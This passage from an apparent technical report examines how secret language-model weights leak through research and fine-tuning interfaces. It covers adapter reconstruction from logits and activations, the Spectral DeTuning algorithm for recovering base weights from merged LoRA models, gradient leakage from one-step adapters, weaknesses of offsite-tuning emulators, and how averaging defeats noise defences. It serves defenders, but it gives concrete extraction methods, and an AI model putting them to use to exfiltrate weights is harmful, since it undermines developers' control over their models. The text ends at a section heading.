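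With logits alone, the attack's success depended largely on whether the customer added sentences of its own. When the customer used only its training examples, it did barely better than the baseline on AG News and worse than the baseline on RTE. When it added 512 public sentences to the batch, the attack worked on every task. Adding sentences didn't break any protocol's rules, since the customer chooses its own inputs. Xie and colleagues also report that logits alone gave about 94 percent agreement against SecP-Tuning on SST-2, where the customer again added sentences and the baseline was 88.1 percent.

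The counting method helps explain the difference. RoBERTa-large has a hidden dimension of 1,024, so this adapter has about 131,000 numbers. The SST-2 sentences average 17 tokens, so a batch of 32 has about 544 positions. If the protocol returns the vector at each position, the customer receives about 557,000 numbers, over four times as many as the adapter contains. The logits for the same batch are 64 numbers, two for each sentence. Even with the 512 extra sentences, there are only 1,088 logits, far too few to determine the adapter. The customer had made a functional copy that agreed with the original on 97.8 percent of sentences but probably had quite different weights.

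A single training step was enough partly because later steps added little information. The customer had 16 labelled examples per class, or 32 for the tasks with two classes, so each batch probably contained all of them. Using the last 100 steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on AG News, which has four classes and therefore 64 examples.

Xie and colleagues propose a protocol, also called VeilTune, that returns nothing to the customer. The customer runs the layers below the adapter and splits the activations into two sets of random-looking numbers, one for each party. The two parties then run the whole training step on these numbers without either seeing the real values. Only the company learns the finished adapter. In tests, its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training. A run on SST-2 took 2.5 hours on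 a fast network and generated 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party. Like SLIP's random masks, this kind of secure computation can't protect a research interface, because its users need to see the real values.

### Applying these results to a secret frontier model

The adapter attack did not break the security proofs of the three protocols, because the proofs allowed the customer to see the replies. Similarly, each reply that a research interface permits gives information about the secret weights, whatever its official purpose. The experiments, which used small models, also suggest that richer replies leak information faster, since hidden representations gave a better copy than logits on every task.

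The success rates are much harder to transfer. The example model has over 500,000 times as many weights as the RoBERTa adapter, and an attacker would have no public copy of the layers around them. In every successful theft described here, the attacker already had part of the model. The clients in the VGG-11 experiments had the first layers, the servers in the earlier ones had the last layers, and the customer had everything except the adapter. Most of the attacks also worked less well as the number of secret layers grew. Someone attacking a frontier model trained from scratch would start with none of the layers and face 80 or more secret ones, unless the interface let them study the layers separately.

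Agreement on a two-class task is also a weak measure of success in copying a language model. A model that had never seen the secret adapter's replies agreed with it on about nine out of ten film reviews. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens, hundreds of times per answer. If a copy matched the original's choice 99.2 percent of the time at each token, and the mismatches were independent, it would reproduce a 500-token answer exactly only about 2 percent of the time. Exact reproduction is a harsh test, because a differently worded answer can be just as good, but a developer can still infer little from the 99.2 percent figure about copying general abilities.

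The results apply most directly to a developer whose secret model is a public one with a small adapter. The attacker may not need the right base model, since *StolenLoRA* (2025) reports copying adapted image models with few queries and synthetic images, including in tests across different base models. If the example model were public except for a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices of all 80 layers, and those matrices were all 8,192 × 8,192, the adapter would have about 42 million numbers. An interface that returned the residual stream after one layer near the end would supply that many numbers in 5,120 positions. One that returned it after every layer would need only 64 positions, about the length of a short paragraph. A real attack would need more text, but the customer in the RoBERTa experiment needed only about four times the minimum. Full fine-tuning would change every weight,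 so the attacker would have far more numbers to recover, but would still start from a close approximation of the secret model.

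## Fine-tuning services and the adapters they return

The customer in the RoBERTa experiment had to reconstruct the company's adapter from replies. A fine-tuning service may give the customer the finished adapter, because the customer supplied the data. If the base model is secret, its developer needs to know how much the adapter reveals about the frozen weights.

Fine-tuning services return their results in three ways. Some keep the tuned model on their own servers and let the user query it, some send the user only the adapter, and some send merged weights, which are the original weights with the adapter's update added.

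### What current services return

The services for secret models mostly keep the tuned model. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the user picks an adapter size and gets an endpoint, which is an address for sending prompts to the tuned model. Versions saved during training get endpoints too. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers tune its secret Nova models with LoRA or by changing all the weights. Its *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* refers to an output store that Amazon owns. For one kind of reinforcement learning, AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* states that customers can use the result but can't download, export or view it.

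OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, offers current Microsoft Foundry customers more time to train those two models.

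Fine-tuning services commonly let users download the tuned weights when the base model is public. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes Together AI as a service for open models such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama. A LoRA job there produces an adapter and merged weights, and Together AI sends the merged weights by default. Google puts the complete tuned model in the user's own storage, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker as a service for open-weight models. Tinker lets users download the adapter, which they can then merge with a public copy of the base model, as Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* explains.

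AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists two closed models, Nova and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, alongside Meta's open-weight Llama models. But every download described above is for a model whose weights are public. A research interface that returned adapters for a model with secret weights would go further than anything these guides describe.

### How LoRA changes a matrix

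LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is small, often 16 or so, and α is a fixed number that scales the update. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, *A* and *B* together have 262,144 entries, compared with 67 million in *W*. Adding the product *BA* changes all 67 million entries, but the change depends on only 16 directions of the input and affects only 16 directions of the output.

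### Merged weights as read access

A user with merged weights has the secret model with a small change, which is already read access. If the example model had the rank-16 adapter described earlier on its query and value matrices, the other 59 billion weights in the download would be unchanged. The user could also keep the change tiny by training for a single step at a low learning rate. If the service also returned the adapter, the user could subtract its update to recover the original weights, apart from rounding.

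Some developers might release merged weights on purpose while trying to keep the original secret, for instance because they used the adapter for safety training. One merged model wouldn't reveal how to undo that training. Several might, because each is the same matrix *W* plus a different low-rank update. Take three merged versions of a 3 × 3 matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1&2\\0&5&1\\3&2&6\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}4&1&2\\0&7&1\\3&2&6\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}4&1&2\\0&5&1\\3&2&9\end{pmatrix}$$

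Each update changed a different entry on the diagonal, so at every position at least two of the three matrices still have the original value. Taking the majority value at each position therefore gives the original matrix, with 4, 5 and 6 on the diagonal.

Real updates change every entry a little, so a vote on entries would fail, but the same reasoning works for directions. If the user subtracts the second merged matrix from the first, and the third from the first, *W* cancels both times. The two differences share only the directions of the first update, which the user can then isolate and remove. Three merged models are enough if the numbers are exact and the updates use different directions. If the service started every job from the same *A* and trained only briefly, the updates would share most of their input directions, and the part of *W* along those few directions would stay uncertain.

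### Spectral DeTuning

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, turned this idea into a working attack called Spectral DeTuning. Given *n* merged matrices *W*′₁ to *W*′ₙ, it looks for one shared matrix *W* and *n* low-rank updates *M*₁ to *M*ₙ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W'_i-(W+M_i)\rVert^2\quad\text{with rank } M_i\le r$$

The attack alternates between the two unknowns:

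1. Average the merged matrices to get a first estimate of *W*.
2. Subtract the estimate from each merged matrix and take the singular value decomposition of what is left. Keep only the *r* largest singular values, which gives the closest rank-*r* matrix, as the estimate of that model's update.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its merged matrix and average the results to get a better estimate of *W*. Go back to step 2 until the estimates settle.

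The attack treats each matrix separately, needs no training data and never runs the model. It can recover the weights of Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

The method was slow and inaccurate at high ranks, so Horwitz and colleagues start with a lower rank and raise it whenever progress stalls. In their test on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, more than 95 percent of layers reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁶ or less with this gradual increase, compared with fewer than 40 percent without it.

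An attacker who doesn't know the adapters' ranks can work them out from the merged matrices. The difference between two merged matrices has a rank of at most the sum of their two adapters' ranks, and comparing many pairs gives the individual values. This worked in all of the hundreds of combinations tested. The comparison also exposes a model tuned from a different base, because the difference between its matrix and the others has full rank.

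The table gives the typical error per weight in the tuned matrices before and after the attack. These figures are square roots of the paper's mean squared errors. The paper averages those errors over layers on a logarithmic scale, so a few layers where the attack failed would barely change the averages.

| Model | Merged models used | Error of one tuned model | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
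| Vision Transformer | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, instruction tuning | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from an online marketplace, where strangers had trained them for their own purposes. On a measure of how different two images look, the recovered model's images scored 0.009 against the original's, while a fine-tuned model's scored 0.514. The recovered Mistral models also wrote nearly the same text as the original.

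The third column matters more for a research interface. Before any attack, a single tuned Mistral model was typically within 0.00005 of the original at each weight. For comparison, rounding a weight of around 0.02 to bfloat16 causes an error of about 0.00003. Spectral DeTuning is therefore a threat to a developer who wants to hide what the fine-tuning removed, but the first merged download is enough to expose the model if the developer wants to keep all of it secret.

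Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against the attack. They tested only LoRA, and they expected models with full fine-tuning to be the hardest case. They also expected later methods to need fewer merged models, which fits the argument that three models can be enough. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, also published in 2024, cites the attack but studies a different leak instead, estimating how many images someone used to tune a model.

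### What a downloaded adapter contains

Spectral DeTuning doesn't work on adapter files, because they contain *A* and *B* but not *W*. However, the server trained *A* and *B* with gradients that it computed using *W* and all the other secret weights.

Let *G* be the weight gradient of the matrix, the sum over tokens of each backward signal δ times its input vector *x*. By the chain rule, the gradients of the two factors are

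$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

Training normally starts with *B* at zero and *A* random, so that the adapted model is at first identical to the original. The second gradient is then zero, and *A* doesn't move. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the file contains the starting matrix *A*₀ and

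$$B_1=-\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A_0^\top=-\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i \delta_i\,(A_0x_i)^\top$$

The user can read *A*₀ from the file and divide out the constants, which leaves the secret model's weight gradient projected onto *r* directions.

In the earlier example of a weight gradient, the input was (1, 2) and the backward signal was (3, −1). With a rank of 1 and *A*₀ = (1, 1), the projected gradient is (9, −3). The user can see that the backward signal points along (3, −1) or in the opposite direction. The user learns much less about the input, because an input of (2, 1) would have produced the same file, even though its full gradient would have been different.

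A second training step provides much of the missing information. *B* is no longer zero, so *A* now changes by a multiple of *B*₁ᵀ*G*, which in the example is proportional to the input, (1, 2). A user who downloads the adapter after each of the first two steps can subtract one *A* from the other to find the input's direction. For short texts, returning adapters could therefore come close to returning weight gradients, with the consequences described earlier. For example, an adapter on both matrices of a standard feed-forward block would give the directions of the vector entering the first matrix and the vector leaving the nonlinear function.

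This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which services may not use. Thinking Machines' *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter*, a tutorial for Tinker, trains a rank-16 adapter for one step and downloads the 146-megabyte result, so users can get one-step adapters through ordinary use of the service. However, the tutorial uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry's gradient so that the first step moves almost every entry by the same amount, up or down. The file then reveals only the sign of each entry of the projected gradient.

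Later steps bring back some information about gradient size but mix it with the effects of earlier steps. An adapter trained for thousands of steps on large batches is the sum of many gradients, each computed on a slightly different model. Separating them would be much harder than reading a one-step adapter, although a user who picks the data can order many jobs that differ in one example.

None of the adapter studies cited here recovers base weights from adapters alone, but they do extract other information from the files. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts what an adapter does and how well it performs without running the base model. Different pairs of LoRA factors can produce the same update, since doubling *B* and halving *A* leaves it unchanged, so the method first converts all equivalent pairs to one standard form. A service that returned adapters in that form would hide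 the original factors, but not the information in their product.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use the size of an update to tell whether an image classifier was trained on particular data. They train one adapter on the data with the correct labels and another with shuffled labels. The two updates are about the same size if the data is new to the classifier, but the correct labels need a smaller update if the classifier was trained on it. A user could compare two adapter files this way without seeing *W*, and would learn something about the secret model's training data, which a developer may also want to protect.

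### How many adapters it would take

The size of the file puts a hard limit on what one adapter can reveal. At 16 bits each, the 42 million numbers in the example model's rank-16 adapter take up 84 megabytes, so a user would need at least 1,670 such adapters to hold all the weights. The minimum rises if each job trains for only one step:

| What each adapter reveals | Bits per adapter | Minimum for all the weights |
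|---|---|---|
| All entries of *A* and *B* | 671 million | 1,670 adapters |
| *B* alone, after one step of gradient descent | 336 million | 3,340 adapters |
| Signs of *B* alone, after one step of Adam | 21 million | 53,400 adapters |

One-step jobs are cheap, so even the last figure may not put off a determined user if nobody limits the number of jobs.

Trained adapters seem to hold less information than their file size would allow. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Random sequences are unpredictable, so if the adapted model assigns one a higher probability than chance, the adapter must have stored something about it. They added sequences until the total information stored stopped growing. On a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, compared with 3.95 for full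 fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number, and those figures were still rising when training ended.

How much an adapter stores depends on which matrices it is attached to. On the small model, adapters on feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they stored more than four times as much. At 2 bits per number, the example adapter on query and value matrices would hold about 84 million bits, and it would take 13,000 such adapters to match the size of the model.

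Tan and colleagues measured how much training data an adapter can store in a form that changes the model's predictions. A reviewer shouldn't treat that capacity as a safe limit on what an adapter reveals about the base weights, because someone looking for those weights can read the numbers in the file directly, including digits that have no noticeable effect on any prediction. The file size is the only limit that holds whatever the user does with the adapter. The capacity measurement is more useful to a developer who trains an adapter on private data and wants to know how much of it the file could expose.

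### What hosted tuning reveals

If the tuned model stays on the server, the user sees only its replies, and the earlier counts apply to them unchanged. But the user can now send the same prompt to the model before and after a known change and compare the replies.

If the interface returns full logits, this comparison can reveal whether the tuning changed the last layer, much as Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish training checkpoints. The user puts logits from both versions in one matrix and counts the large singular values, as Carlini and colleagues did for single models. For the example model, the count stays at 8,192 if both versions share the same final projection. A rank-16 adapter on that layer would add up to 16 new directions, for a total of at most 8,208, and full fine-tuning could add thousands. These numbers come from the algebra, not from an experiment. A light fine-tune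 might change the matrix so little that rounding hides the new directions.

If fine-tuning leaves the last layer unchanged, the unknown matrix *G* from the logit attack (not the weight gradient, which is also written *G*) is the same before and after training. The user can then measure, in one fixed set of coordinates, how far training moved the final hidden vector for any prompt. That movement combines the effects of every tuned layer, so it doesn't reveal the weights of any single layer.

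Training reports can also reveal information about a model. Google's Gemini service displays tuning metrics while a job runs. If such metrics include the loss on a dataset the user chose, they reveal log-probabilities in the way described earlier. After one small step of gradient descent, the loss on the training batch falls by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so the user can estimate that length from the loss before and after the step.

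Hosted tuning also runs a job to the user's specification on a computer that holds the secret weights. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* notes that customers can't log in to the main training machine to check its memory or graphics processors. A research interface that let users supply their own training code would need to restrict that code just as tightly, because a custom loss function or logging routine could copy weights into the metrics.

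## Fine-tuning through a compressed copy of the model

A hosted fine-tuning service needs the user's training data, and some users, such as hospitals, may not be allowed to send theirs. In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) proposed that the model's owner instead send the user a few of the model's own layers and an emulator, a compressed stand-in for the rest. The user trains the real layers on private data, keeps the emulator frozen, and returns only the trained layers. The owner then uses them to replace the original layers in the full model.

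The user trains complete transformer layers, not LoRA adapters. For language models, Xiao and colleagues chose the first two and last two layers, because training both ends worked much better than training the same number of layers at one end.

### How the owner makes the emulator

During training, gradients must pass back through the middle of the model to reach the first two layers. The emulator must therefore resemble the original middle closely enough for those gradients to point in roughly the right direction. But if the emulator performs too well, the user has no reason to return the trained layers and use the full model.

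Xiao and colleagues make the emulator by dropping layers at regular intervals. To keep *k* of *m* middle layers, numbered from 0, the owner keeps the layers numbered

$$\left\lfloor j\cdot\frac{m-1}{k-1}\right\rfloor,\qquad j=0,1,\dots,k-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Keeping 4 layers out of 7, for example, leaves layers 0, 2, 4 and 6. A transformer can keep working after this because each layer only adds its result to the residual stream, so the next layer still receives a usable vector. *CRaSh* (2023) also found that neighbouring layers tend to do similar work.

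If the owner has enough computing power, distillation can then repair some of the damage. The owner trains the emulator *E*\* to produce the same vectors as the original middle layers *E*, by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert E^*(x_i)-E(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where each *x_i* is a hidden representation that enters the middle layers. For GPT2-XL, Xiao and colleagues cut 44 middle layers to 16 and distilled them on a thirtieth of the Pile, a public collection of text. They couldn't afford to distil the two largest models, so those emulators consisted of original layers with nothing changed.

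Xiao and colleagues also tried compressing the middle layers by deleting small weights or storing weights in fewer bits. They counted it against these methods that the tuned emulators were almost as good as the plugged-in models.

### How well the plugged-in model works

The table gives average scores, in percent, over the eight question-answering benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used. They didn't have the resources to fully fine-tune the two largest models either.

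| Model | Full model, untuned | Emulator, untuned | Emulator, tuned | Plugged-in model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 41.9 | 37.7 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.5 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | – |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 52.1 | – |

Offsite-tuning gave 80 percent of the benefit of full fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and 88 percent on OPT-1.3B. Combined with LoRA, it also ran about 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and used less than a fifth of the memory.

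### What the gap measures

Xiao and colleagues treat the performance gap between the tuned emulator and the plugged-in model as evidence that the model stays private. Their reasoning is commercial, since users will return to the owner only if the emulator performs worse.

By that standard, the protection is weak for the two smaller models, where the gap is 2.9 and 2.4 points. Both tuned emulators also beat the untuned full model, so a user who wants only the tuned skill can get a model that is better at it than the original. On two image models with about a billion weights each, the gap averaged only 0.4 points over six datasets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large and small models hardly differ on such easy tasks, and expect a bigger gap on harder ones. But the gap can't show how many weights have leaked, because it changes with the test while the user holds the same weights.

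An owner could lose three different things here, and the gap measures only one of them:

- **Exact weights.** The layers the user trains start as exact copies of the owner's, and so do any emulator layers that the owner hasn't changed.
- **Altered weights.** Distilled or compressed layers differ from the originals but still carry information about them.
- **Capability.** The user can run the emulator, tune it and use it for anything, including harmful tasks.

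The gap can be badly misleading. OPT-6.7B has by far the widest, about 17 points, yet its owner would give away most of the model. The user receives exact copies of 22 of its 32 equal-sized layers, or 69 percent: 4 to train and 18 in the emulator. With the embedding table, which the user also needs to run the model, that is about 4.6 billion of the 6.7 billion weights, or 70 percent.

For GPT2-XL, only 4 of the 48 layers (8 percent) are exact copies, and another 16 are distilled versions of original layers. Distillation here protects the exact weights but also makes the emulator more capable. After tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the emulator had a perplexity (lower is better) of 30.5 without distillation and 17.6 with it.

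An owner who makes emulators in several sizes could reveal much more of the model. The OPT-6.7B emulator leaves out ten of the 28 middle layers: numbers 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 26. If the owner gives a second customer an emulator with 17 middle layers instead of 18, the same formula keeps seven of the ten layers that the first customer lacks. Together, the two customers would have 29 of the model's 32 layers. An owner can avoid this by making every smaller emulator from the layers of the largest one, as long as no customer receives the missing layers as trainable layers.

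### Later emulators

In *ScaleOT*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024) measure how important each layer is to the model and replace the least important quarter with very small networks. They train only those networks, using ordinary next-token prediction on public text. They then compress the attention matrices in the remaining emulator layers by keeping only the largest singular values. This compression lowered the tuned GPT2-XL emulator's score from 48.5 to 45.0 percent, but lowered the plugged-in model's score only from 50.1 to 49.3 percent.

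Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, compress the model without any training and write the trade-off into the method. If δ is the change that compression makes to the weights *w*, and ℓ is the loss, they look for the δ that minimizes

$$\big|\nabla \ell(w+\delta)-\nabla \ell(w)\big|-\lambda\big(\ell(w+\delta)-\ell(w)\big)$$

The first term is small if the emulator gives the user nearly the same gradients as the full model. The second favors compression that makes the emulator perform worse, and the owner can give it more weight by raising λ. GradOT approximates both terms from first and second derivatives of the loss, then uses them to decide which singular directions of the attention matrices to keep and which feed-forward units to delete.

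GradOT prepared an emulator of OPT-1.3B in about ten minutes, compared with 60 hours for the original method and 5 hours for ScaleOT. The plugged-in model averaged 49.8 percent, almost the same as full fine-tuning, and the tuned emulator averaged 45.0 percent. On LLaMA-7B, the untuned model scored 49.8 percent and the plugged-in model scored 58.2 percent. Tuning raised the emulator's score from 41.0 to 52.1 percent.

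λ controls the gap less precisely than the formula suggests. GradOT has one λ for attention and another for feed-forward blocks. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, raising the attention λ from zero to its highest value widened the gap from 2.4 to 4.2 points. Raising the feed-forward λ from 0 to 100 widened it only from 3.4 to 3.8, and at 1,000 the gap shrank to 1.8 because the plugged-in model got worse too. The test has only 500 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

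Neither method keeps most of the weights secret. ScaleOT doesn't change the feed-forward blocks in the layers it keeps, and GradOT deletes some units but doesn't change the others. The table shows the share of each model's layer weights that the user receives, excluding embeddings. The shares are calculated from the published settings, given that feed-forward blocks hold two thirds of a layer's weights in these models.

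| Method and model | Exact copies | Present in altered form | Gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning with distillation, GPT2-XL | 8% | 33% | 2.9 points |
| Offsite-tuning without distillation, OPT-6.7B | 69% | None | 17 points |
| ScaleOT, GPT2-XL | 53% | 22% | 4.3 points |
| GradOT, OPT-6.7B | 59% | 29% | 5.2 points |

The altered weights in the last two rows are compressed attention matrices, and this compression leaves the largest components intact. If a matrix has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, keeping one singular value replaces the 1 with a zero but still reveals the 5 exactly. Deliberately disguising weights can also fail to protect them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack on schemes that shuffle, rescale or mask weights before putting them on a user's device. The attack works because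 no combination of these changes effectively hides the directions of a matrix's columns.

Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLEOT*, make a similar distinction between protecting a model's parameters and protecting its capabilities. They object that existing emulators "often retain substantial inference capabilities" and could be misused. Their method keeps the emulator's loss a fixed margin above the original's while keeping the two models' gradients aligned. This addresses misuse of the emulator as delivered, but a higher loss doesn't by itself mean the file contains fewer of the original weights.

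### Tuning without an emulator

In *PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023), the user receives far less of the model. The user submits a prompt, and the owner returns the final hidden vector at each step, along with a copy of the final projection. The user pairs each vector with the token that should have come next and trains a small low-rank network on these pairs. To generate text, the user mixes this network's predictions with the full model's, relying on the network most at the start of a sentence.

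On OPT-1.3B, PEMA raised the English-to-German translation score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 9.6 to 12.9, while offsite-tuning lowered it to 7.7. On OPT-30B, PEMA added only one point for translation, from 18.2 to 19.2, but ten for rewriting informal sentences formally, from 60.4 to 70.8.

PEMA discloses little more than an interface that returns full logits, since those already reveal the final projection up to an unknown matrix. Kim and colleagues note that commercial providers don't share the final projection, and suggest that users could train a replacement. The larger drawback is for the user, who has to send prompts to the model's owner during training and whenever the tuned model is in use, though the target answers stay private during training.

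### Could a user rebuild the missing layers?

Xiao and colleagues left this question to future work, and nobody appears to have published an attack that rebuilds a full model from one of these emulators. The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that one would be difficult. The user has the layers around each gap, and in the OPT-6.7B emulator no two missing layers are next to each other. The user can also query the full model once the owner has plugged in the trained layers. If the user returns those layers untrained, the queries go to the original model.

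The way ScaleOT builds its emulator suggests that a rough repair is easy. With 12 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers replaced by tiny networks, and before any compression of attention, the untuned emulator scored 39.8 percent, compared with 41.9 for the full model. Training those networks takes only public text and the surviving layers, which a user would have. However, Yao and colleagues had the full model when they picked the layers that mattered least to its performance. Repeating the surviving layers, as *CRaSh* does, helps much less. In the GradOT comparison on OPT-1.3B, it raised the tuned emulator's average from 43.2 to 43.6 percent.

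*Position* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment at a larger scale. The attacker has all but a few layers of Llama2-70B, fills the gap with randomly initialized layers, and trains them on about 51,000 examples of the full model's replies. The attacker could copy most of the model's abilities when the owner hid only the last layers, but when the owner hid the first two instead, the copy was about as poor as one made without any of the original layers. The published version, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports this pattern across five models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights.

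Offsite-tuning gives the user the first two layers, which protected the model best when hidden in those experiments. But it hides more layers, spread through the middle of the model, and Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two ends is less informative there. Their attacker could also see the vectors leaving the hidden layers, which an offsite-tuning user can't. An owner should assume that a capable user could recover some of the lost performance, though probably not the exact missing weights.

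### When to send a compressed copy

No published experiment applies offsite-tuning to a secret frontier model. GradOT's largest test used LLaMA-13B, and Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to try a 70-billion-weight model. *EMLoC* (2025) uses emulators to save memory rather than to protect weights. It lets a user tune a 38-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card, but the user needs the original model to run the result.

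Size is also an obstacle, because a third of a model like GPT-3 is still huge, as Xiao and colleagues point out. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so the user would have to hold and train through almost 120 gigabytes. For the example model, an emulator with a third of the middle layers, plus the four outer layers, the embedding table and the final projection, would total about 27 billion weights.

A compressed copy makes sense when the training data can't leave the user's machines and the owner can accept permanently losing control of the copy. Once the user has the file, the owner can't limit or withdraw access as it could with a hosted service. A company with an ageing model, or one only slightly better than public models, might accept that. The developer of a frontier model probably shouldn't, particularly if the copy contains exact layers from the original model or could help with dangerous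 tasks.

Even for a hospital, the data protection is incomplete. The trained layers go back to the model's owner and may have memorized patient records. In OPT-6.7B, these layers contain about 800 million numbers, and Xiao and colleagues haven't ruled out reconstructing the data from them. Their method also leaves privacy during use to other methods, since doctors must send their prompts to the owner's servers, where the tuned model runs. *PISA*, a 2026 proposal based on split learning, aims to protect both the data and the model during tuning without a compressed copy.

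The emulator is unsuitable for most research. A scientist who finds an unusual neuron or a hidden behaviour in it can't be sure that the full model has the same one, and would still need to check the hosted original.

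## Noise, rounding and query limits as defences

A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can add noise to its replies, round the numbers, remove features or limit the number of queries. Each measure makes some attacks harder, but several looked much stronger in tests against a fixed attack than against an attacker who adapted to them.

### Noise and averaging

The simplest kind of noise is a fresh random number added to every value the server returns. A user can reduce it by sending the same request many times and averaging the replies. If the noise in one reply has typical size σ, the noise in an average of *k* replies is

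$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Cutting the noise to a hundredth takes 10,000 repeats. An attack that needed 8,192 positions would then need 82 million, which is a serious obstacle only if the interface also limits how much a user can request.

The server can stop this kind of averaging by calculating the noise from the input and a secret key, so that a repeated request gets the same reply. Carlini and colleagues simulated such noise on the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage. They say that more noise makes the final projection harder to extract but the outputs less useful.

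Fixed noise doesn't stop a user from averaging over different inputs. Suppose a user is solving for a matrix with *n* inputs from *N* positions of activations, and the noise is a fraction ρ of the typical size of the outputs. If the inputs vary equally in every direction and *N* is much larger than *n*, the relative error in the weights is about

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}$$

With 10 percent noise and 8,192 inputs, 819,200 positions (roughly eight novels of text) reduce the error to about 1 percent. The user never has to repeat an input, because least squares averages the noise across positions.

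Averaging also helps honest researchers. Someone who compares average activations over hundreds of prompts would hardly notice 10 percent noise, though someone studying a single prompt would. Noise is therefore most useful when an attacker needs far more measurements than a researcher does and a query limit stops the attacker from collecting them.

Adding noise to logits will also probably blur the recovered weights long before it hides the model's width. In Khilar's toy model, noise blurred the recovered weights but never concealed that the model had 64 hidden dimensions. Even when the noise was on the same scale as the logits, the 64th singular value was 2.56 times the 65th, compared with about 25,000 times at the lowest noise level.

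Full logits are hard to protect because they are redundant. In the example model, the true logits lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions, while independent noise spreads over all 128,000. A user who has mapped the smaller space can discard the part of each output that lies outside it, without making another query. This removes 94 percent of the noise's variance and cuts its typical size to a quarter.

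Random variation in the server's calculations gives even less protection. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service returned slightly different outputs for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. They solved this by leaving the two most likely tokens without a bias. The gap between those tokens' log-probabilities then identifies which version of the output a reply came from, so the user can sort the replies before combining them. The researchers estimated that with four versions, getting a full list of probabilities would take 133,000 calls instead of 25,000, and mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,724 instead of $512.

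Chen and Gong tested noise in token choices by simulating a server that returned the wrong one of two tokens 10 percent of the time. Asking each question once, as in their original method, recovered the logits exactly in only 17 of 2,520 attempts. Repeating each question until the answers clearly favoured one token succeeded in 2,502. This took 243 replies on average instead of 48, so the defence multiplied the attacker's work by five. A service that chose the wrong token that often would also spoil most of its text for everyone else.

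Noise can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's final projection and fed them random numbers, which made the model appear to have 1,024 hidden dimensions instead of 768. The extra columns were too small to affect its predictions much. However, if the random numbers change with every request, a user can send one prompt twice and subtract the replies. The true logits cancel, leaving only the directions of the added columns, and 256 such differences would be enough to identify all of them. To prevent this, the server would have to keep the random numbers fixed for each prompt. Even then, they would disguise the width without removing the real weights from the replies.

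### Rounding and larger steps

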